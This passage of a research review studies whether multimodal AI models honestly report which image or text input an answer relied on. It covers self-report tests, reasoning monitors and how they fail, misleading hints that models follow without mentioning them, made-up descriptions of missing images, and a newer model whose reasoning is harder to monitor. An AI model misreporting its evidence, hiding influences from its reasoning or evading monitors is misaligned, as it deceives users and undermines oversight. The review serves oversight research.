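The researchers apply the rule once to the answers the model claims it would give and once to the answers it does give. Suppose a model with both inputs answers "Drama, Romance":

| | Plot alone | Poster alone | Attribution |
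|---|---|---|---|
| What the model claims | Drama, Romance | Drama | the plot suffices |
| What it does when tested | Drama | Romance | neither suffices alone |

According to the self-report, the plot alone would have led to the same list. That is wrong, because the answer from the plot alone missed a genre. If the answer from each input alone had matched the answer from both, the attribution would be that either input suffices. The test doesn't require the film's real genres, since it only compares the model's answers with one another.

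The study covered ten models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. All ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the main experiments. Besides the task using the 300 films, the models did three others. In the first, the model decides from a formula or a graph whether a function is even, odd or neither. In the second, it works out the largest possible flow through a network from a table of capacities or a drawing. In the third, it answers multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six camera images, split into two sets of three.

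### Too much credit for the plot

The models' claims about films, pooled over all ten, differed a good deal from what they did:

| Attribution | Claimed | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot suffices | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster suffices | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either suffices | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither suffices alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

Adding up the rows shows that the models overstated how often the plot would have been enough, either alone or as one of two sufficient inputs. They reported this in 77% of cases, but it was true in 45%. For the poster, the reported and actual rates were both about 37%.

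The models may still have credited the wrong posters, because these totals don't show whether a claim was right for a given film. Javadov and colleagues report case-by-case agreement only for the two smallest Gemma models. On films, the claimed and tested attributions matched in about 42% of cases.

### Predicting what a missing input would change

The models did worse when they had one input and had to predict the effect of the other. The table gives the median over 20 combinations for each task (ten models, each with either input missing).

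| Task | Answers the model said would change | Answers that did change |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Network flow | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations, more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed at all.

The figure for films is partly due to strict scoring, which counts a single added or dropped genre as a change. The researchers rescored the eight open models, counting two lists as the same if at least half of the genres found on either list appeared on both. By this looser standard, restoring the missing input changed 22.1% of the answers, while the models had predicted that 0.4% would change. These rates are much lower than under strict scoring, but the models still missed nearly all of the changes.

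A more serious problem is that the answers were unstable. The researchers used one prompt to get plain answers and another to get answers with a self-report. When the open models had only a film's plot or only its poster, switching between these prompts changed their genre lists in a median of 60% of cases. Adding the missing plot or poster while keeping the plain prompt changed the lists about as often, in 61% of cases. Much of the change that the models failed to predict may therefore have had little to do with the evidence in the missing input.

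Restoring the missing input had a more distinct effect on the other tasks. It changed 26% of answers to the driving questions, compared with 19% for switching prompts. For network flow, the figures were 26% and 17%.

The prompt may also have discouraged models from predicting a change, because it described repeating their genres as "the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". When the researchers removed this sentence for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the median share of changes they predicted on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The actual share was 68.8%, so the wording explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

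### Warnings that the evidence is insufficient

A model that can't predict how its answer would change might still detect that it lacks evidence. That would help someone overseeing it, since a warning could prompt a further search.

On films, the models flagged their input as insufficient in a median of 11.6% of cases. These warnings were usually right, since restoring the other input changed the answer in 77.6% of flagged cases. But the models flagged only 13.9% of all the cases where the answer changed.

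The 77.6% is high partly because film answers changed so often. Warnings placed at random would have been right about 70% of the time. Among the open models, the median advantage over random placement was 6.4 percentage points.

The warnings were much more informative on driving questions. Fewer than a third of the answers changed, yet the warnings had a median precision of 100% and caught a median of 58.6% of the changes. Results varied widely, and in some combinations the model caught none of the changes.

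Reasoning before answering may sometimes help. Javadov and colleagues switched it on for the two smallest Gemma models. When the smaller one saw only the poster, it warned of insufficient evidence in 57% of cases, up from 6%, and caught 58% of the changes. When given only the plot, neither model warned much more often. Assistants that reason by default could do better than the main results suggest, but Javadov and colleagues didn't test this on the larger models.

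### Right about the source, wrong about the model

The network task helps explain why models misreport which input they relied on. Its table of capacities and its drawing contain the same information, so either is enough to work out the flow. The models said that either would have sufficed in 88.3% of cases, but when they were tested on each input alone, both answers matched the one they gave with the two together in only 54.6%.

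The models were much worse at reading the drawings than the tables. Their accuracy was a median of 31.6 percentage points lower with the drawing alone. Even Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% with the table to 73.4% with the drawing. When a model said the drawing alone was enough, the drawing did contain the information needed to solve the problem, but the model often couldn't solve it that way.

The same mistake could easily arise with the chart and the paragraph about cycling. Asked whether it would have answered 31% from the chart alone, a model might say yes because the chart contains that number, even if it would have misread the bar. The model would then be reporting which sources support the answer, although the question was which source it relied on.

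### Driving questions with a marked camera view

Self-reports did better on the driving questions, which come from *Where Does the Answer Come From?* by Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026). Each question comes with images from six cameras around a car. For nearly all of the 122 questions, annotators confirmed that one view showed the critical evidence more directly than any other. The rest have no supporting view.

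Wang and colleagues asked models to pick the supporting view. The Claude model they tested was right 82.6% of the time, GPT-5.4 77.5%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 12.6%. The Claude model was right on 97% of the questions about the front of the car but only 46% of those about the sides.

Wang and colleagues also report that in 192 of 732 trials a model picked the wrong view but answered correctly, which they take as a sign that the answers don't rest on the right evidence. However, the correct answers come from separate runs in which the model received only the right view. A model could pick the wrong view in one run and use the right one in the other, so the count doesn't show that a model answered any question without the right evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also accounts for 86 of the 192 trials.

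Javadov and colleagues used 55 of these questions and split each question's cameras into two sets of three, without regard to where the evidence was. The annotated view was therefore in one set or the other. They then compared the annotation with the model's claims and with the behavioural test, in which they ran the model on each set alone:

| | Self-report | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 504 | 504 |
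| Pointed to exactly one set | 291 | 175 |
| Of these, pointed to the annotated set | 283 (97.3%) | 152 (86.9%) |

Over all 504 cases, the self-reports pointed to the annotated set 56% of the time, and the behavioural test pointed to it 30% of the time. The self-reports agreed with the annotation reliably more often than the test did for seven of the ten models, and the test agreed with it reliably more often for none. The annotation was also relevant to how the models behaved, since every model answered more accurately with the annotated set than with the other one, by a median of 27.9 points.

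The behavioural test is at a disadvantage on such questions because a model with only four options can reach the same answer by luck or by guessing from the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra was right 85.5% of the time with one set of images and 90.9% with the other, so it often didn't need the annotated view. In such cases the test counts either set as sufficient, which happened 60.5% of the time overall. The model reported this in only 41.1% of cases, and its self-reports were the better guide for deciding which images to check.

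It is less clear whether the models' reports reflect what they had relied on. A model can identify the annotated view by processing the images again, without any record of how it reached its answer. When GPT-5.6 Terra gives the same answer without the annotated set, the answer didn't depend on that set, even though a report naming it correctly identifies the evidence.

A simple habit could also produce many correct reports. The front camera held the evidence for 38 of the 52 questions with an annotated view. For the other 14, the annotated camera had a two-in-five chance of being in the same set as the front camera. A model that always named the front camera's set should therefore be right about 84% of the time:

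(38 + 14 × 0.4) ÷ 52 ≈ 0.84

The self-reports did better, at 97.3%, but only in cases where they named a single set, which may have been easier.

### When one input reproduces the answer

If the plot alone and the poster alone each lead to "Drama", they are redundant, and the attribution rule credits both even if the model ignored one. The model may also answer from memory. Given only a film's title, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B achieved 93% of the score it got with the plot and poster. Posters usually show the title, so a model that seems to infer the genres from a poster may just recognise the film. A run with neither input would show how often memory or guessing leads to the same answer, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

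The rule can also miss an input that the model did use. If the plot supplies two genres and the poster a third, neither reproduces the full list alone, so the rule correctly marks neither as sufficient. But it doesn't measure how much each contributed. Measuring how the probability of the answer changes, as Shapley values do, would show their contributions in more detail.

Asking for the self-report also lowered accuracy by a median of 3.6 points across the open models. With both inputs on the network task, the median loss was 18.4 points. The self-reports therefore apply to a model that has to explain itself while answering, which may behave differently from one that only answers.

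### Adapting the questions to retrieved sources

None of the four tasks involves retrieval or citations. The model has at most two inputs, or two sets of images, and the researchers remove one entire input or set. An assistant with twenty retrieved sources would have to distinguish among many more candidates, and several of them would often contain the same fact.

The questions could still be adapted. Take the chart and the paragraph about an invented city, which both say that cyclists made 31% of trips. An experimenter could ask the model for three predictions along with its answer, and then run each condition:

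| Question to the model | Correct prediction if it can read both sources |
|---|---|
| What would you answer without the chart? | 31% |
| What would you answer without the paragraph? | 31% |
| What would you answer without either? | I don't know |

The third question matters most because only it shows whether the model recognises that its answer depends on the sources at all. A model could get the first two right by repeating its answer. For a real city, a model that had memorised the figure should predict 31% on the third question too.

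### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that a faithful explanation has to describe the process that produced the answer. Tests that change the input and compare outputs don't examine that process, so they can show only whether the model's outputs agree with one another, which is self-consistency. The paper is about text-only models, but its argument applies equally to images.

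On their account, self-consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Different parts of the network may produce the answer and the explanation, and the two may agree even if the explanation doesn't describe how the answer was produced. A deceptive model could also keep its explanations consistent while hiding how it reached its answers.

Parcalabescu and Frank support their case by running several published tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The results differed widely between tests, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same thing. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, but they don't claim that it measures faithfulness either.

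Javadov and colleagues accept the point and make no claim about what happens inside the models. This matters little for their purposes, because "From the plot alone I would answer Drama" is a claim about behaviour, and running the model on the plot alone is the right way to check it. Testing which input a model relied on doesn't require knowing what happens inside it either.

The objection is stronger when someone wants to trust a self-report in untested situations. On the functions task, a model that always predicted "no change" would typically be right about 93% of the time. That high accuracy would not show whether the model could recognise a case in which the missing input mattered.

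Inconsistency isn't conclusive either. A model can fail the test because its genre list changes with the wording of the prompt, even if it gave the best available account of its first answer.

### Do self-explanations help to predict behaviour?

An imperfect explanation can still help an observer predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using only text. They gave 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families short descriptions and asked them questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Other models then tried to predict its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

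The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, their error rate falls from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the average gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

Some explanations did the opposite. For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

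Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is consistent but small. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. Most of the benefit to a predictor therefore comes from a sensible account of the case that another capable model could also have written.

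A different kind of test found no such advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained text models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. For example, renaming two parameters in a short piece of code reduced how often Gemma 3 misdescribed it from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. Training on thousands of such experiments made models much better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

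The two results are compatible if private knowledge exists but is slight, or if it appears in free explanations by larger models but not in yes-or-no predictions by small ones. Either way, training may improve self-reports by teaching a model general facts about how it behaves, without giving it access to the cause of a particular answer.

Models also find it hard to judge how large a change would be needed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, all now old, what change to a person's age or education would alter the income they predicted. The suggested changes altered the prediction 97% of the time but were often larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models suggested changes that altered the prediction only 36% of the time. Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study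 of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models' suggested edits changed their own predictions 12 points more often with each doubling in model size. Javadov and colleagues found that larger models were not comparably better at predicting the effect of a missing image or text.

Self-reports could therefore be somewhat informative on average and still be unreliable about one missing source. The positive results come from tasks that give a short description with a few listed features and a choice between two answers. Mayne and colleagues describe their score as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is at stake.

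If someone can run the model again, the simplest remedy is to check its claim before showing it to the reader. Kamalov (2026) tried this in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. A prediction model estimated whether patients would develop Alzheimer's disease, and a separate language model wrote the explanations, so these were not self-reports. When a patient lacked a brain scan or another costly test, the explanations were right only 27% to 41% of the time about whether the missing result would change the prediction. Checking the explanations against the prediction model and having the language model correct them raised accuracy to 69% for open language models and 99.9% for a commercial one.

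## Looking for image or text reliance in the written reasoning

Many multimodal models write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model, called a monitor, can read this reasoning and judge whether the image or the text led to the answer. The first model doesn't have to answer an extra question about what it relied on, and the monitor reads reasoning from the same run that produced the answer. The monitor can still be wrong, because the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer, or the monitor may misread the reasoning.

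Measuring how often a monitor is right requires answers whose cause is already known. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, produced such answers by giving models misleading hints.

### A wrong hint beside a diagram

The researchers used maths problems with diagrams, in a version that puts the whole problem inside the picture. The text of the prompt therefore contained nothing the model needed. They then added one sentence or so of text that pointed to a wrong answer, in one of four forms:

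- A Stanford professor has given this answer.
- The user thinks this is the answer.
- A line of debugging output links this answer to a reward.
- The model has bribed someone for the exam solution, and may choose whether to use it.

Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The researchers kept only the problems that the model got right in more than half of its runs without the hint, so that a wrong answer was unlikely to mean that the problem was too hard. The effect of a hint is then

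total effect = P(hinted answer | hint present) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

The hints consistently raised the share of hinted answers, except for the debugging line, which had the weakest effect. The professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

### Scoring the monitor

The monitoring experiment covered four open models. Two were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL (7B and 32B), which learned to follow instructions without special training in long reasoning. The other two were Qwen3-VL-Thinking models (8B and 32B), which reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length before answering. A fifth model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, served as the monitor and had two separate tasks:

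- In hint detection, it read the hint along with the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.
- In modality attribution, it received no information about a hint and judged whether the model had used the image to reach its answer.

The monitorability score combines sensitivity, the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor flags, and specificity, the share of other answers that it does not flag.

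monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that flags 80% of the hint-driven answers and correctly leaves 70% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that gives the same verdict every time scores 0, so a score below 0.25 may just mean the monitor nearly always gives the verdict "image".

The score also allows for chance. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 10% of runs without the hint and in 60% with it. The total effect is 50 percentage points, so the hint accounts for at least 50 of every 60 hinted answers. The model might have given the other ten anyway, so the score doesn't penalize the monitor for failing to find the hint's influence in those.

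### Which monitor did better

The paper plots the scores for each model without printing their values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. The better monitor depended on how the model had been trained:

| Models | Hint detection | Modality attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Weaker, because the reasoning mentions the hint less often | Better, because short reasoning visibly conflicts with the image or the answer |
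| Reasoning-trained | Better, because the reasoning often mentions the hint | Weaker, because long reasoning looks as if it comes from the image |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find an angle in a diagram, and the hint about the bribe gave 90° as the answer. The model calculated 55°, noted that this wasn't among the choices, and answered 90° without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. The hint monitor concluded that the model had ignored the hint. The modality monitor correctly judged that the answer didn't come from the image, because the calculation didn't lead to 90°.

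In another case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly worked out a length of 2√3 from a diagram and confirmed it with a second method. It then wrote that the professor had said 6 and that the instructions told it to follow the professor, though the hint contained no such instruction, and it answered 6. This time the hint monitor was right, but the modality monitor attributed the answer to the image.

In the second case, the model openly stated why it changed its answer, although Sánchez Villegas and colleagues present the case as an example of long, fluent reasoning hiding reliance on text. The monitor's explanation shows that the monitor misread the final answer as 2√3. Its instructions also told it to rule against the image if the model made observations from the image and then abandoned them. Giving the monitor the final answer separately might prevent some errors like this.

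Using a different monitor didn't solve the problem. InternVL3-38B detected hints about as well as the original monitor but did worse on modality attribution for every model. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original on modality attribution, though the researchers tried it with only one hint and two models. Neither monitor is among the strongest models now available.

The modality monitor's success with short reasoning may not carry over to ordinary use either. It caught the 90° answer because the reasoning didn't match the answer. The experiment kept only problems that the model could usually solve, so a mismatch was a good sign that the hint had interfered. On harder problems, a model may get stuck and guess, and the monitor could wrongly flag the guess as reliance on text.

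The comparison between instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models is also uncertain, because the instruction-tuned models were from the older Qwen2.5-VL generation and the reasoning-trained ones were from Qwen3-VL. Other changes between the two generations may explain some of the difference.

### What a monitor gains from knowing the hint

A monitor that has been told about the hint can search the reasoning for it. This helps most with long reasoning, where the only mention of the hint may be one sentence about a professor after pages of geometry. The modality monitor has to decide whether the geometry determined the answer, and it is instructed to start by listing every phrase that refers to the image. Long reasoning about a diagram will produce a long list even if the last step doesn't use the diagram.

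Access to the hint helped less with the instruction-tuned models because the hint monitor looked only for explicit mentions. If the reasoning never mentioned the hint, the monitor was instructed to conclude that the model had ignored it. It could therefore miss the influence of a hint it had been given, as it did with the 90° answer.

The two monitors differed in both what they knew and what they had to judge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of knowing the hint. A cleaner test would ask one question, such as whether the diagram or some other input determined the final choice, and tell the monitor what the hint was in only half of the trials. Flagging an answer whenever either monitor objected would have caught both cases above, but it would also include both monitors' false alarms.

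In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which misleading sentence may have influenced a model. But people running a retrieval system know which sources the model received, and so do people overseeing a web-browsing assistant if they have a record of the pages it opened. They could ask a monitor whether an answer came from a particular chart or the paragraph beside it, rather than asking about images and text in general. If the chart and the paragraph give the same figure, however, the reasoning may mention both without showing which one the model relied on.

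Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also drew the hints inside the picture. Most hints had about the same effect as they did in text and were about as easy to detect. The debugging line had too little effect as text for a reliable score on most models, but it did influence answers when it appeared in the picture. A model that follows a hint drawn in the picture relies on the image, but not on the diagram. An audit should therefore record which part of the image the answer depended on, because recording only "image" or "text" would miss this difference.

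### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning would be a poor guide to what an answer relied on if models always chose the answer before they began reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this in 18 models by comparing their answers before, during and after the reasoning. The models often committed to an answer early, and later steps mostly reinforced that first choice.

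The reasoning still changed many answers. On the 436 problems shown only as pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct went from wrong to right in 146 cases and from right to wrong in 47. For the Thinking version, the numbers were 162 and 16. These changes affected more than 40% of the problems for each model, so the reasoning was more than a justification added at the end, although it may still omit some of the influences on the answer.

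Training may partly explain the omissions. When the researchers removed the chat template, the standard formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, hint detection improved for the instruction-tuned models. They suggest that training on human feedback had made these models less likely to report using a hint, and that removing the template weakened this effect.

Tests that don't involve images show other mismatches between a model's written reasoning and what influenced its answer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of its own model GPT-5.2, describes cases in which the model clearly stated in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, but was still more likely to choose a wrong answer when the hint was present. In other cases, the reasoning appeared to use a hint, but the grader found no effect on the answer. A monitor that relies on the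 written reasoning will miss the hint's influence in the first kind of case and raise a false alarm in the second.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), monitorability generally rises as models write longer reasoning. This can be consistent with the finding that long reasoning makes it harder to tell whether the image or the text mattered more, because a longer text gives a model more chances to mention a particular influence without showing how much it mattered. The extra chances also fit the better hint detection in reasoning-trained models.

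The visible answer alone is much less informative than the written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a text-only study of open models, found that a monitor reading only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. For two of the models, it would have missed more than 90%. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the influence.

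Newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would omit an ordinary source.

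### Describing an image that isn't there

A false report of relying on an image is easy to identify when the model received no image, because any description of what it sees must have come from somewhere else. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call such a description a mirage. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ranging from X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models without the pictures.

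The mirage rate is the share of responses that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, as judged by GPT-5. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average rates above 60%. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most of these rates to between 90% and 100%. Telling a model to rely on the image can therefore increase false claims about an image, at least when none is provided.

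The descriptions were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read a Texas number plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones models wrote when given real images.

Such responses would be a useful test of a modality monitor because the correct verdict is known. The monitor used by Sánchez Villegas and colleagues checks for specific visual details that lead to the answer. A mirage can contain such details and a coherent argument based on them, so a monitor that reads only the text would have little basis for rejecting it.

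Asadi and colleagues give another example of why written visual reasoning is weak evidence that a model used an image. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat both the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist. It also wrote explanations comparable to the reference explanations, although it could not process images.

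### How much accuracy survives without the image

The researchers also ran standard benchmarks with the images removed and divided each model's accuracy by its accuracy with the images. On average, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. This figure includes correct guesses, however, and on multiple-choice questions these can be a large share. Their counts for GPT-5.1 make it possible to take out what random guessing would achieve, assuming four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the others:

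| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

About half of the model's advantage over guessing remains. Evidently, the question's wording, the answer options or memory can supply much of the information the image was meant to provide. A correct answer with a plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the image.

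GPT-5.1 did worse on most categories of question when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and a reason. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, and can then use hidden patterns in the questions. The requests for a guess and a reason may also have affected its accuracy. Either way, a test that announces the missing image may underestimate how well a model can answer without it. Javadov and colleagues avoid this problem in their plain-answer prompts for films, functions and networks, which never mention the withheld input.

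### Missing-image tests by developers

OpenAI has tested several models on questions about scientific charts after removing the charts. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the others come from the system card for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Format of the answer | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
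| o3 | Not separated | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Not separated | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Strict | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Lenient | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Strict | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Lenient | 54% |

OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, including tasks with a missing image. The low rate shows that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, but the later figures suggest that the improvement doesn't necessarily carry over to later models.

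A strict format might require the model to output only an integer, so it can't mention the missing chart. OpenAI says this partly explains GPT-5.2's high rate. The strict format can't be the whole explanation, because the model still answered more than half of the questions under the lenient format, well above GPT-5.1's rate. GPT-5.2 also invented most of the blurred labels in the figures that Oamen and colleagues showed it.

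"Deceptive" is a rather strong word for a bare number. The test for GPT-5.2 measures whether the model attempts an answer, and a model that gives only an integer hasn't said it saw a chart, though a reader would probably assume it had. The invented descriptions in Asadi and colleagues' test are more clearly false self-reports.

More recent figures from Anthropic's tests cover a broader category, prompts with missing context. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on these prompts, up from 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures don't show how the models do on missing images alone.

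Rates also vary with the prompts. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions that referred to missing images. The models declined to answer about 82% of the time because no image was attached, and invented a diagnosis the other 18%. That 18% is far below the rates in Asadi and colleagues' test, although the models came from the same three developers.

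The software around a model also affects how often it detects a missing image. Asadi and colleagues found that models did so more often in the developers' chat products than when accessed directly through the programming interface. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this advantage. The simplest safeguard against a failed upload is ordinary code that checks whether the image arrived, since this doesn't depend on the model.

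### When the image is there

Checking whether an image was attached doesn't show whether the model ignored it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone doesn't show this either, so it labels each response by comparing what the model writes with and without the image. It then tests whether the model's internal activity can predict the label.

As with any test that deletes a source, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The comparison is more informative for detailed descriptions. A model without the image is unlikely to guess a number plate shown in the photo, so a correct plate is good evidence that it used the image, provided the text doesn't contain the number.

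Reasoning models don't reliably notice when an image lacks something they need. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), removing critical visual information made models write more about rechecking the image and their own reasoning, but they still seldom declined to answer. A monitor shouldn't treat a sentence such as "let me look at the figure again" as evidence that the model found anything there.

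## Making citations follow what the model used

Developers who want a model's citations to match the sources it used can change how the model cites or which sources it has when it writes. Both are easier with some knowledge of how the model chooses what to cite.

### How Llama decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied this choice in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They instructed the model to cite a relevant document and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They then used activation patching, which meant copying internal values between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the irrelevant document stated some other fact in a sentence with the same structure.

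The researchers measured how each patch changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. The effect of a patch is the part of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

recovery = (patched preference − preference with irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

If the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after the patch, the recovery is 50%.

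The decision to cite builds up in stages. An early layer marks the name "Uganda" in the document, and the mark carries over to the same name in the question. Attention heads in layers 10 to 20 add to the signal, and late layers raise the score of the citation bracket. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. Citing therefore seems to need several conditions at once.

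The model relied largely on matching names, which is a sensible way to follow these instructions. If the relevant document is the only one that names Uganda, a model that just looks for the name will always cite correctly. Adding a document that says "Uganda borders Kenya" would test whether the name alone is enough for the model to cite a document.

The values at the answer word mattered less, but this result should be interpreted cautiously. A model computes its next token at the last word it has written, so the late layers must combine the decision there, and the researchers did see effects at that position. They had expected the answer word to matter more if citing depended on having used the document. But they didn't map how the model produces the answer, so answering and citing may still share components.

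### Turning citations up and down

Strengthening the components that promote citing restored most of the missing citations, and weakening them to 0.6 times their normal strength removed 9 of 13 wrong ones. Across the full set of simple questions, 1.1 times normal strength worked best. Stronger settings also added citations to irrelevant documents, so the intervention seems to change how much the model cites overall.

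It helped much less with questions that need several documents. Van Dort and Heuss tried it on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, counting a success only if the model cited every required document and no others. The success rate rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The number of cases with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 at the best setting, still under 2% of the questions. Some near misses, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number, didn't count.

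The share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 55% to 64%. That would be surprising if these components only handled citations, so citing and answering may be less separate than the simpler questions suggested. The citation score measures agreement with the documents that annotators marked as necessary, so an intervention could improve it without making the model more likely to cite what it used.

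### Reading citations from attention

*MultAttnAttrib* derives citations for a finished answer from selected attention heads, so the model doesn't have to write them. It selects the heads by testing all 1,536 in Qwen3-VL-30B on 90 practice questions, 30 each about text, images, and both together.

They ran each question once with the original document and once with the evidence replaced by material from another document. The replacement text had the same length and the replacement images the same dimensions, so positions in the two inputs matched. For each practice question, a head earns

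(attention to the evidence − attention to its replacement) × focus

Focus is near 0 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the document and near 1 for a head that concentrates it. The method uses the heads with the highest totals for attribution. Eleven heads were in both the top 20 for text and the top 20 for images, so a set chosen on text alone would miss some of the heads that locate images.

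The developers call this a causal analysis, and it does intervene by replacing the evidence. But it keeps the answer fixed and scores only the change in attention, which may not affect what the model writes. Ranking heads by how much they change the probability of the answer would come closer to testing reliance.

The method scores text using a window about as long as a typical passage in the practice set, and it puts text and image scores on one scale. The developers chose the thresholds for citing text and images so that the citations would best match the annotated evidence. If nothing exceeds its threshold, the method cites the highest-scoring item, so it has no way to show that an answer came from memory.

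The table gives F1 on the 608 test items. "Retrieval" means a search step first narrowed the document to five pieces of text and five images.

| Method | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted | 48.5% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| *MultAttnAttrib* | 59.6% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
| *MultAttnAttrib* with retrieval | 66.5% | 78.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 59.6% | 73.2% | 51.1% |
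| GPT-5.4 with retrieval, captions in place of images | 88.8% | 75.9% | 66.3% |

The attention method clearly beat prompting on the same model and was about seven times faster. It also matched or beat GPT-5.4 when both had the whole document. With retrieval, GPT-5.4 was far ahead on text and somewhat ahead on mixed evidence, but still behind on images.

Agreement with the annotated evidence can't show that an answer relied on an image. With retrieval, GPT-5.4 scored 76.3% on image evidence when it had the images and 75.9% when it had only captions, so a model can evidently identify the annotated image about as well without processing any images.

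The benchmark supplies the answers, so the scores don't show what Qwen would rely on when writing its own. The method could also run on answers Qwen writes, and would then read the attention that was active while Qwen wrote them. Editing the top-scoring chart and asking the question again would show whether the answer had relied on that chart.

### Evidence that passes through the reasoning

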